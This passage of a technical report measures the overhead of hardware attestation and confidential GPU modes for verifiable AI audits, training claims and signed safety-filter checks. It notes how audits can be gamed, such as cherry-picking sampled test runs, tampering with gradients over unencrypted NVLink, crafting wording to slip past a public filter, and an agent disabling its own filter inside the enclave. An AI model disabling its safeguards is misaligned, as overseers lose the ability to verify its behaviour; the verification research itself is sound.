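MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The multiplication takes about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds per record in every job, so the overhead depends on how much other work each record needs. Training GPT-2 takes 43 milliseconds per record, whereas computing the statistics takes less than 4.

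For the single prompt, the program first hashed all 15 gigabytes of Llama, which took 27 of the 29 extra seconds. The quote and the GPU report took 0.75 seconds. At the same hashing speed, about 0.55 gigabytes per second, a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each would take a little over four minutes to hash. The overhead is much lower for 50 prompts because a service can hash the model once and use the result for many answers.

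Chantasantitam and colleagues report lower percentages than the table because they divide the extra time by the new total. They report 66% for the single prompt, which took almost three times as long as before. Their abstract puts the overhead of common operations below 11%, but even by their method, Llama's overhead is slightly higher, at 11.2% for the MMLU test from disk and 11.4% for the 50 prompts.

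In the talk *Towards Verifiable ML Properties using Trusted Hardware*, Duddu gives an even lower figure, under 5%, for Laminator and PAL\*M together, with exceptions for inference and for statistics on datasets read from disk. The figure holds for Laminator, for PAL\*M's fine-tuning, and for PAL\*M's training and tests when the data are in memory. It is too low for GPT-2 training and MMLU tests with data read from disk, where the overhead was between 8% and 13% depending on the model. In *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, a talk about the same two systems, Asokan lists them separately and gives up to 10.1% for PAL\*M's tests. The 5% figure should therefore be cited for Laminator.

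An auditor may also need to link PAL\*M's unusual dataset hash to a standard one, since public reference values normally use standard hashes. PAL\*M can sign a statement that both hashes came from the same data. Producing this statement took 337.5 seconds for 1% of BookCorpus, which suggests more than nine hours for the whole collection, but the developer would only have to do it once per dataset.

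Chantasantitam and colleagues checked their protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on cryptographic protocols. Under their assumptions, an operator who controls the host can't forge a claim or replay an old one unnoticed. They model the virtual machine and the GPU as a single trusted unit and exclude physical attacks, including a swap of the GPU, which a developer that owns the machine could attempt.

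They leave training across several machines to future work. The dataset hash, at least, is suited to it, since each machine could hash its own share of the data and the results could be multiplied together. A run on 10 trillion tokens, split into GPT-2's sequences of 1,024 tokens, would have almost 10 billion records. At 2.44 milliseconds each, hashing them would take one worker about nine months, or 1,000 workers less than seven hours. That looks practical, but nobody has shown how an auditor should check thousands of separate claims or what should happen if one machine cheats.

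### Safety benchmarks without a GPU

*Attestable Audits* keeps the test secret from the developer and the model secret from the auditor. Each party encrypts its files for an enclave on Amazon Web Services (AWS). The enclave runs the test and signs the score together with hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. A later step lets a user check that an answer came from the model that received that score.

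The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B on four processor cores, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered MMLU questions, text summaries and toxic requests. The comparison runs did not use a TEE, so these figures include its overhead.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Four cores, enclave | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Four cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
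| Eight cores, no enclave | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| L40S GPU, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 |

On the same number of cores, the enclave reduced speed by about 10% but more than doubled the price, because it required a larger rented machine. Compared with the GPU, the enclave was 110 times slower and 48 times more expensive. The paper's introduction gives the cost relative to a GPU as 21.7 times, but that figure matches the four-core run without an enclave.

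The paper estimates that a finished version on GPUs with confidential mode would have an overhead "as small as 5×", but it does not measure this or specify the baseline. PAL\*M later ran a similar job, an attested MMLU test on an H100. Its hashing and attestation added at most 13% to a baseline that already used confidential mode. A fivefold slowdown would therefore have to come mostly from confidential mode or the rest of the software.

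Memory limits forced the prototype to use a compressed model with four bits per weight. The design lets a TEE do the compression and sign a statement that the compressed model came from the full one. A developer could then deploy the full model and present the compressed model's audit as an approximation of its behavior. However, the signature would not prove that the two models behave alike. The compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU in the enclave, while the 16-bit version scored 58.9% on the GPU, though the gap was partly due to a different context length.

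### Signing each answer

Safety filters run on every answer, so a developer who wants to prove that they ran needs many more signatures. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) put an AI agent and a publicly known filter inside an AWS enclave. A small program passes the agent's inputs and outputs through the filter. The enclave then signs the program's measurement and a hash of the request and the response, so a user can check that the named filter ran.

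Jin and colleagues tested two filters, Llama Guard 3, which classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki, which checks factual claims against the web. The filters took 28% to 30% longer inside a TEE than outside one, and the agent's responses took 25% to 38% longer. The paper gives an average increase of 34% in response time, but this matches only the two results from the toxic-chat data. The average of all four results is about 30%. Response times in the TEE also varied widely, with a mean of 2.8 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.7 seconds.

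Jin and colleagues attribute most of this delay to encryption and to the proxies that carry the enclave's network traffic. Producing the signed attestation took 98 milliseconds, about 3% of the time for a response and its Llama Guard check, and the user could verify it in 5 milliseconds. Both the agent's model, GPT-5.1, and the filters' models ran on outside services, so the experiment doesn't measure how long a model would take inside the enclave. The auditor also has to trust those services to run the models they advertise. The rented machine cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a basic one, mainly because the enclave needs more memory.

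In simulated attacks, verification caught every altered filter, attestation and response. But a filter may run as intended and still miss unsafe content. Llama Guard caught only 54% of the unsafe examples in the test, and because the filter has to be public, a malicious developer can search for wording that gets past it. The agent might also disable the filter if it can run commands inside the enclave. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise proof that the filter ran as proof of safety.

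*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) keeps the models inside the TEE, on the same type of hardware as PAL\*M. The system answers questions about private documents for people who are not allowed to see the documents. A language model with 7 to 9 billion parameters writes the answer. A monitor, Qwen3-8B, then checks whether the answer reveals sensitive details, and if it does, the system rewrites it. The TEE signs the monitor's verdict together with the monitor's identity and the signed record of the answer.

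The answer takes about 2 to 3 seconds and the monitor's check another 8.6 seconds. A rewrite adds 29.4 seconds. For questions about a single document, a hardware attestation increases the total by 0.07% to 0.13%, and a signature with an attested key by 0.003% to 0.005%. These percentages would be higher with a faster monitor, because the baseline includes the monitor's time. Still, the check takes more than 10,000 times as long as signing with an attested key. If a metric needs a second language model, signing adds little to the total time. The system also spends about a minute hashing the models when it starts.

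The monitor caught between 75% and 98% of leaks, depending on the task and the model, so, as with the safety filters, a signed verdict can be authentic but wrong. The true detection rates may be lower, because the test only counted sensitive details that another program had already identified.

### The price of one signature

The prototypes also show how much a developer can save by not requesting a new hardware attestation for every claim.

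| System | Operation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Laminator | One SGX quote | 17–32 ms |
| Laminator | One signature with an attested key | 0.2–4.8 ms |
| PAL\*M | TDX quote and GPU report | 0.7–1.6 s |
| Proof-of-Guardrail | One AWS attestation | 98 ms |
| Trusted Model Environment | Hardware attestation shared by six parties, per party | 6.1–6.6 ms |
| Trusted Model Environment | Attested key, per party | 0.4–0.6 ms |

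PAL\*M and Trusted Model Environment use the same processor and GPU models, but their times differ by a factor of about 100. PAL\*M's figure includes the GPU report, while Trusted Model Environment's covers a TDX quote for each claim, with the attestation software started in advance. An operator who needs a fresh GPU report each time can expect a time closer to PAL\*M's.

Trusted Model Environment reduces attestation overhead either by using a Merkle tree to cover several parties' results with one hardware attestation, or by signing the results with a key that it attests only once. In the task where several parties compare private lists, going from two parties to six cut the attestation overhead per party by 34% to 39%. The overhead did not fall in proportion to the number of parties because each party still needs its own record of what it submitted. Switching to the attested key cut each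 party's share by a factor of 13 to 18, far more than these small batches did, and it avoids the wait for a batch to fill.

For single answers, Laminator's overhead was between 39% and 3,955% with a fresh quote. The worst case was a tiny model that took 0.75 milliseconds to produce an answer and almost 30 to produce the claim. With an attested key, the overhead was 17% to 117%. Duddu and colleagues print this range as 0.17% to 1.17%, and Duddu's talk repeats it, but these figures are ratios with a percent sign added by mistake. For the tiny model, the attested key added 0.88 milliseconds to a baseline of 0.75, which is 117%.

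Even this overhead comes mostly from hashing, because Laminator hashed the whole model again for each answer. For the largest image model, that took about 97 of the 102 extra milliseconds. The baseline also includes 336 milliseconds for loading the model and its input. A service that kept the model in memory and reused its hash would avoid both the loading and the repeated hashing, leaving about 5 milliseconds of signing and output hashing on top of 16 milliseconds of other work. That would still add about a third to the running time of a small classifier. For a language model that takes two seconds to answer, 5 milliseconds would add 0.25%.

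### From single claims to a running record

A claim about a finished job lets the developer choose which jobs to report. In *Attestable Audits*, the same compressed model scored 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6% on MMLU in the three processor set-ups because its answers involved random sampling. A developer could repeat the test and present only the best result, with a genuine signature. The auditor could prevent this by fixing the random seed in the test code, or by requiring an entry in a public log before each test starts. Without such an entry, the host could block the enclave from publishing a bad score.

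Training claims have a similar gap. PAL\*M signs a run's inputs and outputs, but no metrics from the steps in between. If the gradient norm jumped to 50 times its average halfway through and then recovered, the final claim would not show it.

None of these prototypes signs a running series of metrics during training, so none gives a direct measurement of the overhead of Fields's design. Trusted Model Environment comes closest, since it can sign a new verdict for every answer. But its signed statements have no counter, so an auditor could not tell if some were missing. Duddu's talk lists runtime attestation, for monitoring how AI agents use tools, as future work.

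The separate timings do allow a rough estimate. PAL\*M's GPT-2 run took about 24,100 seconds. Suppose it had 10,000 steps and the program signed the gradient norm after each one:

- With an attested key, at 5 milliseconds per signature, signing would take 50 seconds, or 0.2% of the run.
- With a fresh quote and GPU report at every step, at one second each, it would take almost three hours, or 41%.

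Hashing the weights at every step would also be slow. GPT-2 occupies 0.46 gigabytes, which takes about 0.8 seconds to hash at PAL\*M's speed. Over 10,000 steps, hashing would take 2.3 hours, or 35% of the run, before counting the time to copy the weights from the GPU. Hashing them every hundredth step would reduce the overhead to about 0.35%. A program might avoid some of this delay by hashing one checkpoint while the GPU works on the next steps, but it would need a separate copy of the weights that training could not change.

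## Measured overhead on Nvidia's Hopper chips

PAL\*M's baseline already ran in confidential mode, so its percentages leave out the overhead of that mode. Several groups have measured that overhead on the H100 and on the H200, a Hopper GPU with more and faster memory. Their results range from no measurable loss to a 41-fold slowdown. The overhead varies mostly with how often the processor and GPU communicate during a job. The highest figures come from an emulation of a set-up that Nvidia does not offer on Hopper.

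### What crosses the link

A GPU normally copies data straight out of the processor's memory. A confidential virtual machine blocks this, so each transfer takes a detour:

1. The Nvidia driver, running inside the virtual machine, encrypts the data and computes a tag that reveals tampering.
2. The driver writes the encrypted data to the bounce buffer, which lies in memory that the host can read.
3. The GPU's copy engine fetches the data over PCIe, decrypts them and checks the tag.
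4. The GPU stores the data unencrypted in its own protected memory.

Results return by the same route. Both ends count the messages and use the count in the encryption, so the host can't replay an old message.

Nvidia reports in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) that the processor does its share of the encryption in software, which limits its link to the GPU to roughly 4 gigabytes per second. Loading a 16-gigabyte model therefore takes at least four seconds. Inside the GPU, computation and memory access run at full speed. The H100 leaves its memory unencrypted because Nvidia considers memory in the same package safe from everyday physical attack tools.

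Generating text moves only a few kilobytes per token, which takes about a microsecond at 4 gigabytes per second, so bandwidth matters less than the fixed delay of each transfer between the processor and the GPU. The processor directs the GPU by launching small programs called kernels, and the driver has to encrypt these commands too. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) found that a launch took about 2.0 times as long on Hopper in confidential mode, or 2.6 times if the processor waited for the result. One step of a model can involve hundreds or thousands of launches. Software can avoid most of them by recording the sequence once as a "CUDA graph" and replaying it with a single command.

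As a rough guide, ignoring any transfers that overlap with computation:

overhead ≈ (crossings × fixed cost + bytes ÷ bandwidth) ÷ ordinary running time

### A model that stays on the GPU

The first widely cited benchmark was *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, by Jianwei Zhu and colleagues. They ran three language models on single GPUs using vLLM, a popular program for serving such models, with the TEE on and with it off. They measured tokens per second for one request at a time and queries per second at the highest load the GPU could handle.

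| GPU and model | Tokens/s, ordinary | Tokens/s, confidential | Loss, one request | Loss, full load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, Llama 8B | 132.4 | 123.3 | 6.85% | 3.22% |
| H100, Phi-3 14B | 69.8 | 66.6 | 4.58% | 2.31% |
| H100, Llama 70B | 2.48 | 2.48 | −0.13% | −0.36% |
| H200, Llama 8B | 132.8 | 121.0 | 8.84% | 7.55% |
| H200, Phi-3 14B | 73.0 | 68.4 | 6.24% | 7.41% |
| H200, Llama 70B | 4.18 | 4.08 | 2.29% | 0.63% |

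Zhu and colleagues conclude that overhead shrinks as models grow, and their results for the two smaller models on the H100 fit this well. Confidential mode added 0.56 milliseconds per token to the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.69 to the 14-billion-parameter one. The larger model took almost twice as long per token, so a similar delay was a smaller share of its total time.

The result for the 70-billion-parameter model is less informative because the model ran so slowly. Zhu and colleagues compressed it to four bits per weight to fit it on one GPU, and it then needed about 400 milliseconds per token. The H100 can read the model's roughly 35 gigabytes of weights from its own memory in 9 milliseconds, so the software ran roughly 45 times slower than the memory allowed. A delay of 0.7 milliseconds adds less than 0.2% to a 400-millisecond token, but would add 3.5% at 20 milliseconds per token.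 The delay may also not be constant, since it was 5.6 milliseconds for this model on the H200. The paper doesn't report how much the results varied between runs, and the negative overheads on the H100 are presumably noise.

The overhead was also higher on the H200 for every model. Faster GPU memory doesn't explain this for Llama 8B, which had almost the same baseline speed on both cards. The cards were in different servers, so the difference may come from the host.

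Three of the five authors, including Zhu, work for Phala Network, which promotes its confidential AI cloud with these results. Phala advertises "up to 99% efficiency", which applies to the most favourable cases. For an 8-billion-parameter model answering one user on an H100, the study supports 93%.

### A server with a queue

Mozilla researchers found larger losses on the same type of GPU in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026). They rented a Google Cloud machine with one H100 and compared ordinary and confidential instances, sending ten requests per second to Mistral-7B and five to Qwen3-30B-A3B. The average time to the first token was 21.8% longer for Mistral and 27.8% longer for Qwen on the confidential instance.

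They also report that total throughput "drops by 17.7% and 21.1%", but they divide the difference by the confidential figure. A loss is normally a share of the ordinary throughput, which gives lower percentages:

Mistral: (1,458.65 − 1,239.26) ÷ 1,239.26 = 17.7%, but ÷ 1,458.65 = 15.0%

Qwen: (993.80 − 820.31) ÷ 820.31 = 21.1%, but ÷ 993.80 = 17.5%

Based on the published percentages, an operator who switches to confidential mode would need 17.7% more GPUs to get the same output from Mistral.

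The first-token times need more caution. They average 280 seconds for Mistral in ordinary mode and 341 in confidential mode, if the units in the paper are right. The waits are this long because the test overloaded the server. The reported speeds and latencies imply answers of about 1,000 tokens, so the ordinary server could finish about 1.5 answers per second while ten new requests arrived each second, and the queue kept growing.

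In such a queue, the average wait is proportional to the time the server needs per answer minus the time between arrivals. For Mistral, this difference is 0.69 − 0.10 = 0.59 seconds in ordinary mode and 0.81 − 0.10 = 0.71 seconds in confidential mode, an increase of about 21%. For Qwen, the increase is 26%. Nearly all of the reported increase in first-token time therefore follows from the lower throughput, and the added delay would be much shorter on a lightly loaded server. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, the first token from Llama 8B took 29 milliseconds in confidential mode and 24 in ordinary mode.

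Wang and colleagues also ran a test that kept a fixed number of requests in progress. In confidential mode, Qwen's throughput peaked at 0.84 requests per second with 32 requests in progress. In ordinary mode, it was 0.97 with 32 and rose to 1.01 with 40. Near such a limit, a small loss of capacity can cause a long delay. With 32 requests in progress, the median time to first token was 20.8 seconds in confidential mode and 2.9 seconds in ordinary mode, but with 40 or 50 the gap was only 9.7%. An operator who tests confidential mode only under light load could buy too few GPUs.

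Wang and colleagues did no low-level profiling, so they can't say which part of the system caused the losses. They also left Secure Boot off, so they don't claim that the configuration was fully secure.

### Moving whole models

Overhead increases sharply when the weights have to cross the link. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) served three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from one H100, loading only one at a time. Requests for all three arrived in varying patterns over 20 minutes, so the server had to swap models to answer them.

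Ordinary mode handled 45% to 70% more requests than confidential mode, which means confidential mode reduced throughput by 31% (0.45 ÷ 1.45) to 41% (0.70 ÷ 1.70). With a deadline of 40 seconds, the confidential server answered 50% of requests in time and the ordinary server answered 70%. With a deadline of 80 seconds, both answered more than 90% in time.

Once a model was on the GPU, it processed requests at the same rate in both modes. The difference came from loading, as expected from the limit of 4 gigabytes per second. The models occupy between 16 and 27 gigabytes, so each swap would take at least four to seven seconds. The experiment is deliberately unfavourable, though. The three models together occupy 60 gigabytes, and the GPU had 80, so an operator might have kept them all loaded and accepted smaller batches.

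The overhead is higher when a model is too large for the GPU's memory, because the software has to load parts of it repeatedly. *PipeLLM* (2024) reports that confidential mode then reduced throughput by up to 88.2%. When the model fitted in memory and requests were infrequent, performance was similar with and without confidential mode.

A training run normally keeps its weights on the GPUs throughout, so these swapping results don't apply to it. They are more relevant to an auditor who tests many models one after another on the same machine.

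### Training on several GPUs

Training on several GPUs adds traffic between them. In data-parallel training, every GPU has a copy of the model and processes different examples. The GPUs then combine their gradients, usually with a ring all-reduce, which passes pieces of the gradient around a ring. With n GPUs, it takes n − 1 steps to add the pieces up and n − 1 more to distribute the sums. If each GPU must encrypt what it sends and decrypt what it receives, one all-reduce requires 4(n − 1) cryptographic operations per GPU.

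Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated the consequences in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*. Training software starts sending gradients before it has computed them all, so that communication overlaps with computation. For GPT-2 XL, this meant 142 all-reduces per training step. With four GPUs, each would therefore need 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704 operations, compared with 60 for the image model ResNet-50. A training step took 8.68 times as long on average across six models, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL.

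These figures come from an emulation of multi-GPU confidential mode. Nvidia had not released the necessary drivers, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own encryption programs and ran them on the GPUs. They checked the emulation against a real H100 in confidential mode, and the running times for language models agreed to within about 1.3% on average. But that test used one GPU, so it could not validate the traffic between GPUs, which causes almost all of the slowdown. Dedicated encryption circuits might be much faster than these programs. GPT-2 XL also processed only one example per GPU in each step, so there was little computation relative to communication.

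Sending fewer, larger messages reduced the overhead considerably. Lee and colleagues report that increasing each gradient transfer to about 430 megabytes made GPT-2 XL run 7.31 times faster in the emulation, which left it 3.03 times slower than without protection. These figures are inconsistent, since dividing the original 41.6-fold slowdown by 7.31 gives 5.7, not 3.03. A different method, which splits the model's parameters between the GPUs, took 21% longer on two GPUs.

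Nvidia's 2023 white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* described encrypted transfers between GPUs. The multi-GPU mode that Nvidia later released for Hopper, called Protected PCIe, encrypts the link to the processor but not the NVLink connections between GPUs. Nvidia says in *Announcing NVIDIA Secure AI General Availability* that it removed the encryption to improve performance. According to release notes from August 2025 (Nvidia, 2025), a confidential virtual machine can use either one GPU or all eight in a server, so the four-GPU system that Lee and colleagues emulated was not supported.

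Protected PCIe avoids most of the emulated slowdown by protecting less. Gu and colleagues note that an attacker with access to the NVLink connections or switches may be able to read or alter the data passing between GPUs. A developer who owns the server could use this access to alter the gradients, and so the training, while the program inside the TEE kept signing metrics. Lee and colleagues trust only the chips, which is closer to what an auditor would want, so their results are best read as a pessimistic estimate of the overhead of stronger protection.

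Verma and Drean measured the overhead of confidential mode when fine-tuning Gemma 4 31B on eight H200s. Full fine-tuning lost 18.0% of its throughput. LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, lost 32.3% because it does less computation per step but needs much of the same coordination. Exchanges of small messages between GPUs each took an extra 9 to 13 microseconds even though NVLink was unencrypted, and they suspect that bookkeeping in Nvidia's firmware causes the delay. Each figure comes from one run per mode. Verma and Drean work for Tinfoil, which runs AI models on confidential GPUs.

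None of these experiments covers training across several servers. Large clusters often use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets network cards read GPU memory directly, but Nvidia's release notes list it as incompatible with confidential mode, so gradients would have to pass through the CPU. For a model with 70 billion parameters, gradients stored at two bytes each total 140 gigabytes. Moving them once over a 4-gigabyte-per-second link takes 35 seconds, or over four seconds with eight such links in parallel. This could seriously delay training if it happened at every step, but it is unknown how much of the transfer would overlap with computation.

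### Why the figures differ

The studies use different measures, so the table converts each result to the share of ordinary throughput lost.

| Study | Job | Main traffic | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Llama 8B, one H100 | Commands and tokens | 3–7% |
| Wang and colleagues | Mistral and Qwen, one overloaded H100 | Commands and tokens | 15–17.5% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | Three models taking turns on one H100 | Whole models | 31–41% |
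| *PipeLLM* | Model larger than GPU memory | Parts of the model, repeatedly | Up to 88% |
| Verma and Drean | Fine-tuning on eight H200s | Commands and unencrypted gradients | 18–32% |
| Lee and colleagues | Training on four GPUs, emulated | Encrypted gradients | 88% on average, 98% at worst |

The amount of computation between crossings is a better guide to overhead than the parameter count. Zhu and colleagues found less overhead on larger models, but Wang and colleagues found more on Qwen than on Mistral, although Qwen has over four times as many parameters. Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. It therefore does less computation per token than Mistral, so a fixed delay should take up a larger share of its time.

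Higher load usually reduces the loss, because many requests can share the same commands. On the H100, the loss for Llama 8B fell from 6.85% with one request to 3.22% at full load. This makes the 15% loss for Mistral harder to explain, since Mistral is similar in size and ran on a busy server.

Software is a plausible reason for the difference. Modern serving programs prepare the next step while the GPU is working on the current one. Verma and Drean explain that copying a finished token back to the processor, which normally happens in the background, can force the program to wait in confidential mode, leaving the GPU idle between tokens. A program that moves this copy to a separate thread avoids much of the delay. On the newer Blackwell chips, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* attributes the difference between losses of 1–3% and 30–40% to configuration.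 Zhu and colleagues used a 2024 version of vLLM, while Wang and colleagues don't name their serving software, and the two studies also used different drivers and servers. Nobody has yet repeated both tests on one machine to settle the question.

### Adding a signed metric

None of these studies timed the signing of metrics, so the overheads they measured would multiply with those of the prototypes. PAL\*M lengthened the MMLU test with data on disk by 12.6%. If confidential mode had already lengthened that test by 17.7%, the figure for Mistral, the test would take 1.177 × 1.126 = 1.33 times as long as an unprotected one. This is still far below the fivefold overhead that *Attestable Audits* expected from a GPU version.

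A monitoring program also has to get its metric out of the GPU, which adds a crossing. If each reading delays the job by 100 microseconds, taking one reading per one-second training step adds 0.01%, while reading the output entropy after every token of Llama 8B adds 1.3%, since an ordinary token takes 7.6 milliseconds. The program could reduce this overhead by keeping the values on the GPU and collecting them in batches.

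Copying the weights out for hashing takes longer, about 35 seconds for a 70-billion-parameter model, but that is much less than the time PAL\*M would need to hash them.

In confidential mode, Nvidia also disables the GPU's performance counters because an attacker could use them to infer secrets. An auditor therefore can't use them to track how much computation an H100 performs, as Gloria Z suggested. Nvidia offers a developer mode with the counters on, but a GPU in that mode fails attestation.

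## Estimated and measured overhead on Blackwell and later chips

Fields concluded from the Hopper benchmarks that confidential inference was practical on that generation but that confidential training across several GPUs was not. Fields expected Blackwell to solve this, and forecast overheads of 1.0% to 5.6% in February 2026. Four groups have since published measurements. Inference software adapted to confidential mode mostly comes close to that range. Unmodified software often loses a quarter of its throughput or more, and training loses roughly 10% to 30%.

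### The forecast

Fields gives four overhead figures for the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs: 1.0% for pre-training Llama 3.1 405B, 2.5% for LoRA fine-tuning of Llama 2 70B, 4.3% for an image model and 5.6% for a recommendation model. The figures come from Nvidia's documentation and from MLPerf, an industry benchmark for AI hardware. Fields acknowledges that nobody had submitted an MLPerf result from a machine in confidential mode, so the data contained no confidential run to compare with an ordinary one. Fields doesn't show how these sources yield figures precise to a tenth of a percent.

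The forecast also assumes inline encryption on the PCIe link. Circuits at each end would encrypt and decrypt data as it passes, so the GPU could exchange data directly with the confidential virtual machine, without a bounce buffer. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) is a standard for this, but the Blackwell systems that researchers tested in 2026 did not use it. Their processors still encrypted data in software and copied it through bounce buffers. Nvidia's operations guide recommends a recent version of the OpenSSL encryption library because systems with bounce buffers gain most from faster encryption on the processor.

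Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic in hardware. According to a reply in the Nvidia developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, this causes no loss of performance because dedicated circuits work at nearly the full speed of the link. In later tests, however, the links lost 11% to 18% of their bandwidth.

### Paired runs on eight B200s

Those tests come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, which Amean Asad and Ansgar Grunseid published in June 2026. Both work for Confidential.ai, a company with an interest in showing that confidential computing adds little overhead. Their design is still the most careful of the Blackwell studies. They ran each job twice on one server with eight B200s, using the same disks, model files and GPUs, and changed only the GPU's confidential mode and the virtual machine's TDX protection.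 The baseline was also a virtual machine, so the results leave out any overhead from virtualisation.

They restarted the server between runs. In one early test without a restart, a job's overhead appeared to be 16% when it was really 2%, because the GPU had not recovered from earlier work.

| Inference job | GPUs | Ordinary tokens/s | Confidential tokens/s | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 120B, 64 requests at once | 1 | 2,637 | 2,592 | 1.7% |
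| Qwen3-8B, 64 requests, unmodified software | 1 | 11,137 | 6,805 | 38.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 32 requests, patched software | 4 | 2,458 | 2,420 | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 32 requests, patched software | 8 | 2,582–2,586 | 2,493–2,510 | 2.8–3.6% |

The MiniMax figures are medians of five runs in each mode, and the eight-GPU test was done twice. Most of the other results come from single runs, which vary by about two percentage points.

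Asad and Grunseid summarise the overhead of well-configured inference as 1% to 3%, but this applies to fairly long answers. With 1,024-token prompts, MiniMax on eight GPUs lost 14.4% of its throughput when answers had 256 tokens, 7.0% at 1,024 tokens and 1.1% at 2,048. Processing the prompt involves heavy traffic between the GPUs, which causes a delay, and a longer answer spreads that delay over more tokens. An auditor who runs multiple-choice tests, where the answer may be a single letter, should therefore expect an overhead nearer 14% than 1% on a similar set-up.

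Qwen3-8B slowed so much because the blocking token copy that Verma and Drean describe kept SGLang, the program that served it, from preparing the next step while the GPU worked on the current one. The time per token rose from 5.48 to 8.28 milliseconds. Nemotron avoided this slowdown because its design rules out such overlap in either mode.

With patches from Nvidia that move the copy to a separate thread, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on one GPU lost at most 0.6% as the load varied from 1 to 32 requests. But over ten combinations of prompt and answer length, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%, so the paper's figure of "under 1%" for patched single-GPU inference is somewhat optimistic.

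### Commands sent to the GPU

Asad and Grunseid trace the overhead to two causes. One is the communication between processor and GPU, which includes the blocking copies and a delay on every command. To measure that delay, they wrote a small program that does nothing but send work to the GPU. Each command took 3.45 microseconds in ordinary mode and 15.7 in confidential mode, a difference of about 12 microseconds. The command travels over an encrypted channel to a controller on the GPU, and the fixed cost of using this channel far exceeds the cost of encrypting so few bytes. Their rule is:

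extra time per step ≈ commands per step × 12 µs

They apply it to Qwen3.5-9B, served by vLLM to eight users at once. Although vLLM groups commands into CUDA graphs, it breaks the graph at every attention layer, which they say leaves about 185 commands per step:

185 × 12.25 µs ≈ 2.27 ms

An ordinary step took 4.51 milliseconds and a confidential one took 6.79, a difference of 2.28 milliseconds, which almost exactly matches the prediction. The confidential step took 50% longer, which cut throughput by a third.

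The rule implies two ways to reduce the overhead. If larger graphs cut the 185 commands to 20, the extra time would fall to 0.25 milliseconds, or 5.4% of the step. Alternatively, the operator could serve more users at once, which would lengthen each step. The same 2.27 milliseconds would then be 15% of a 15-millisecond step. Grouping commands helped in a second test program, which imitates a language model with 181 commands per step. A confidential step took 2.41 times as long as an ordinary one when the commands were sent one by one, and 1.04 times as long when the whole step was in a single graph.

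The close match for vLLM is weaker evidence than it looks, because Asad and Grunseid also obtain the figure of 185 by dividing the measured delay by 12 microseconds, and they don't show a separate count of the commands. Later in the paper, they attribute the same 50% slowdown to the blocking copy. The rule also fails on their imitation model, where 181 separate commands should add 2.2 milliseconds but added 3.7.

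Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, profiled vLLM on a B300, a later Blackwell GPU, and found that confidential mode added 1.56 seconds to the run. Small copies from the CPU to the GPU, about six per step, accounted for 1.54 seconds of this. Each copy took 1.39 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.03 without confidential mode. They therefore reject the delay per command as an explanation for the overhead.

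Yet merging or reusing these copies cut the time per token by at most a millisecond, from about 30 milliseconds. The time fell substantially only when Yin and Wang stopped vLLM from overlapping its steps. A blocking copy may have to wait for work already under way on the GPU, so the profiler could have counted waiting as copying. That would make the lost overlap the main cause on both vLLM and SGLang, and the 12 microseconds per command a smaller, separate delay. Nobody has yet tested both explanations on the same run.

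### Traffic between GPUs

The other cause is traffic over NVLink, which depends on how the operator divides the model across GPUs. Under tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every layer, and the GPUs combine their partial results after each layer. Under expert parallelism, each GPU holds complete experts of a mixture-of-experts model and receives only the tokens routed to those experts.

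Dividing each layer of MiniMax among four GPUs instead of eight roughly halved the overhead, from about 3% to 1.5%. In the repeated runs in confidential mode, the four GPUs produced 96% to 97% as many tokens as the eight. An operator with eight GPUs could therefore run two copies of the model and nearly double the output.

Asad and Grunseid also compare splits on long prompts with 256-token answers. When MiniMax used tensor parallelism for its attention layers, the loss grew from 9.0% at 4,000 input tokens to 14.5% at 32,000. For a Qwen model without tensor parallelism, the loss shrank from 11.1% to 1.9%. They conclude that operators should avoid tensor parallelism for long prompts. That seems reasonable, but the two tests also used different models and numbers of GPUs, so the split may not explain the whole difference.

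Training needs even more of this traffic. With 16-bit numbers, a 41-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs took 13% longer per step (15.8 seconds instead of 13.95). A mixture-of-experts model of similar size took 11% longer. Asad and Grunseid attribute these increases entirely to encrypted NVLink traffic.

With 8-bit numbers, however, the 41-billion-parameter model took 24% longer, which is more than slower links can explain. The worst bandwidth loss in the paper's tests was 18.3%, which would lengthen a step by at most 22.4%, even if the GPUs did nothing but communicate. The paper attributes the slowdown to 8-bit arithmetic shortening the step and so raising the share of communication, but even in ordinary mode the 8-bit step took 14.5 seconds, longer than the 16-bit step.

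Verma and Drean's measurements suggest a more likely explanation for the missing time. On B300s, every exchange between GPUs took an extra 10 to 15 microseconds regardless of its size, almost the same delay as on Hopper's unencrypted links. Asad and Grunseid measured a similar delay of 11 microseconds for short messages.

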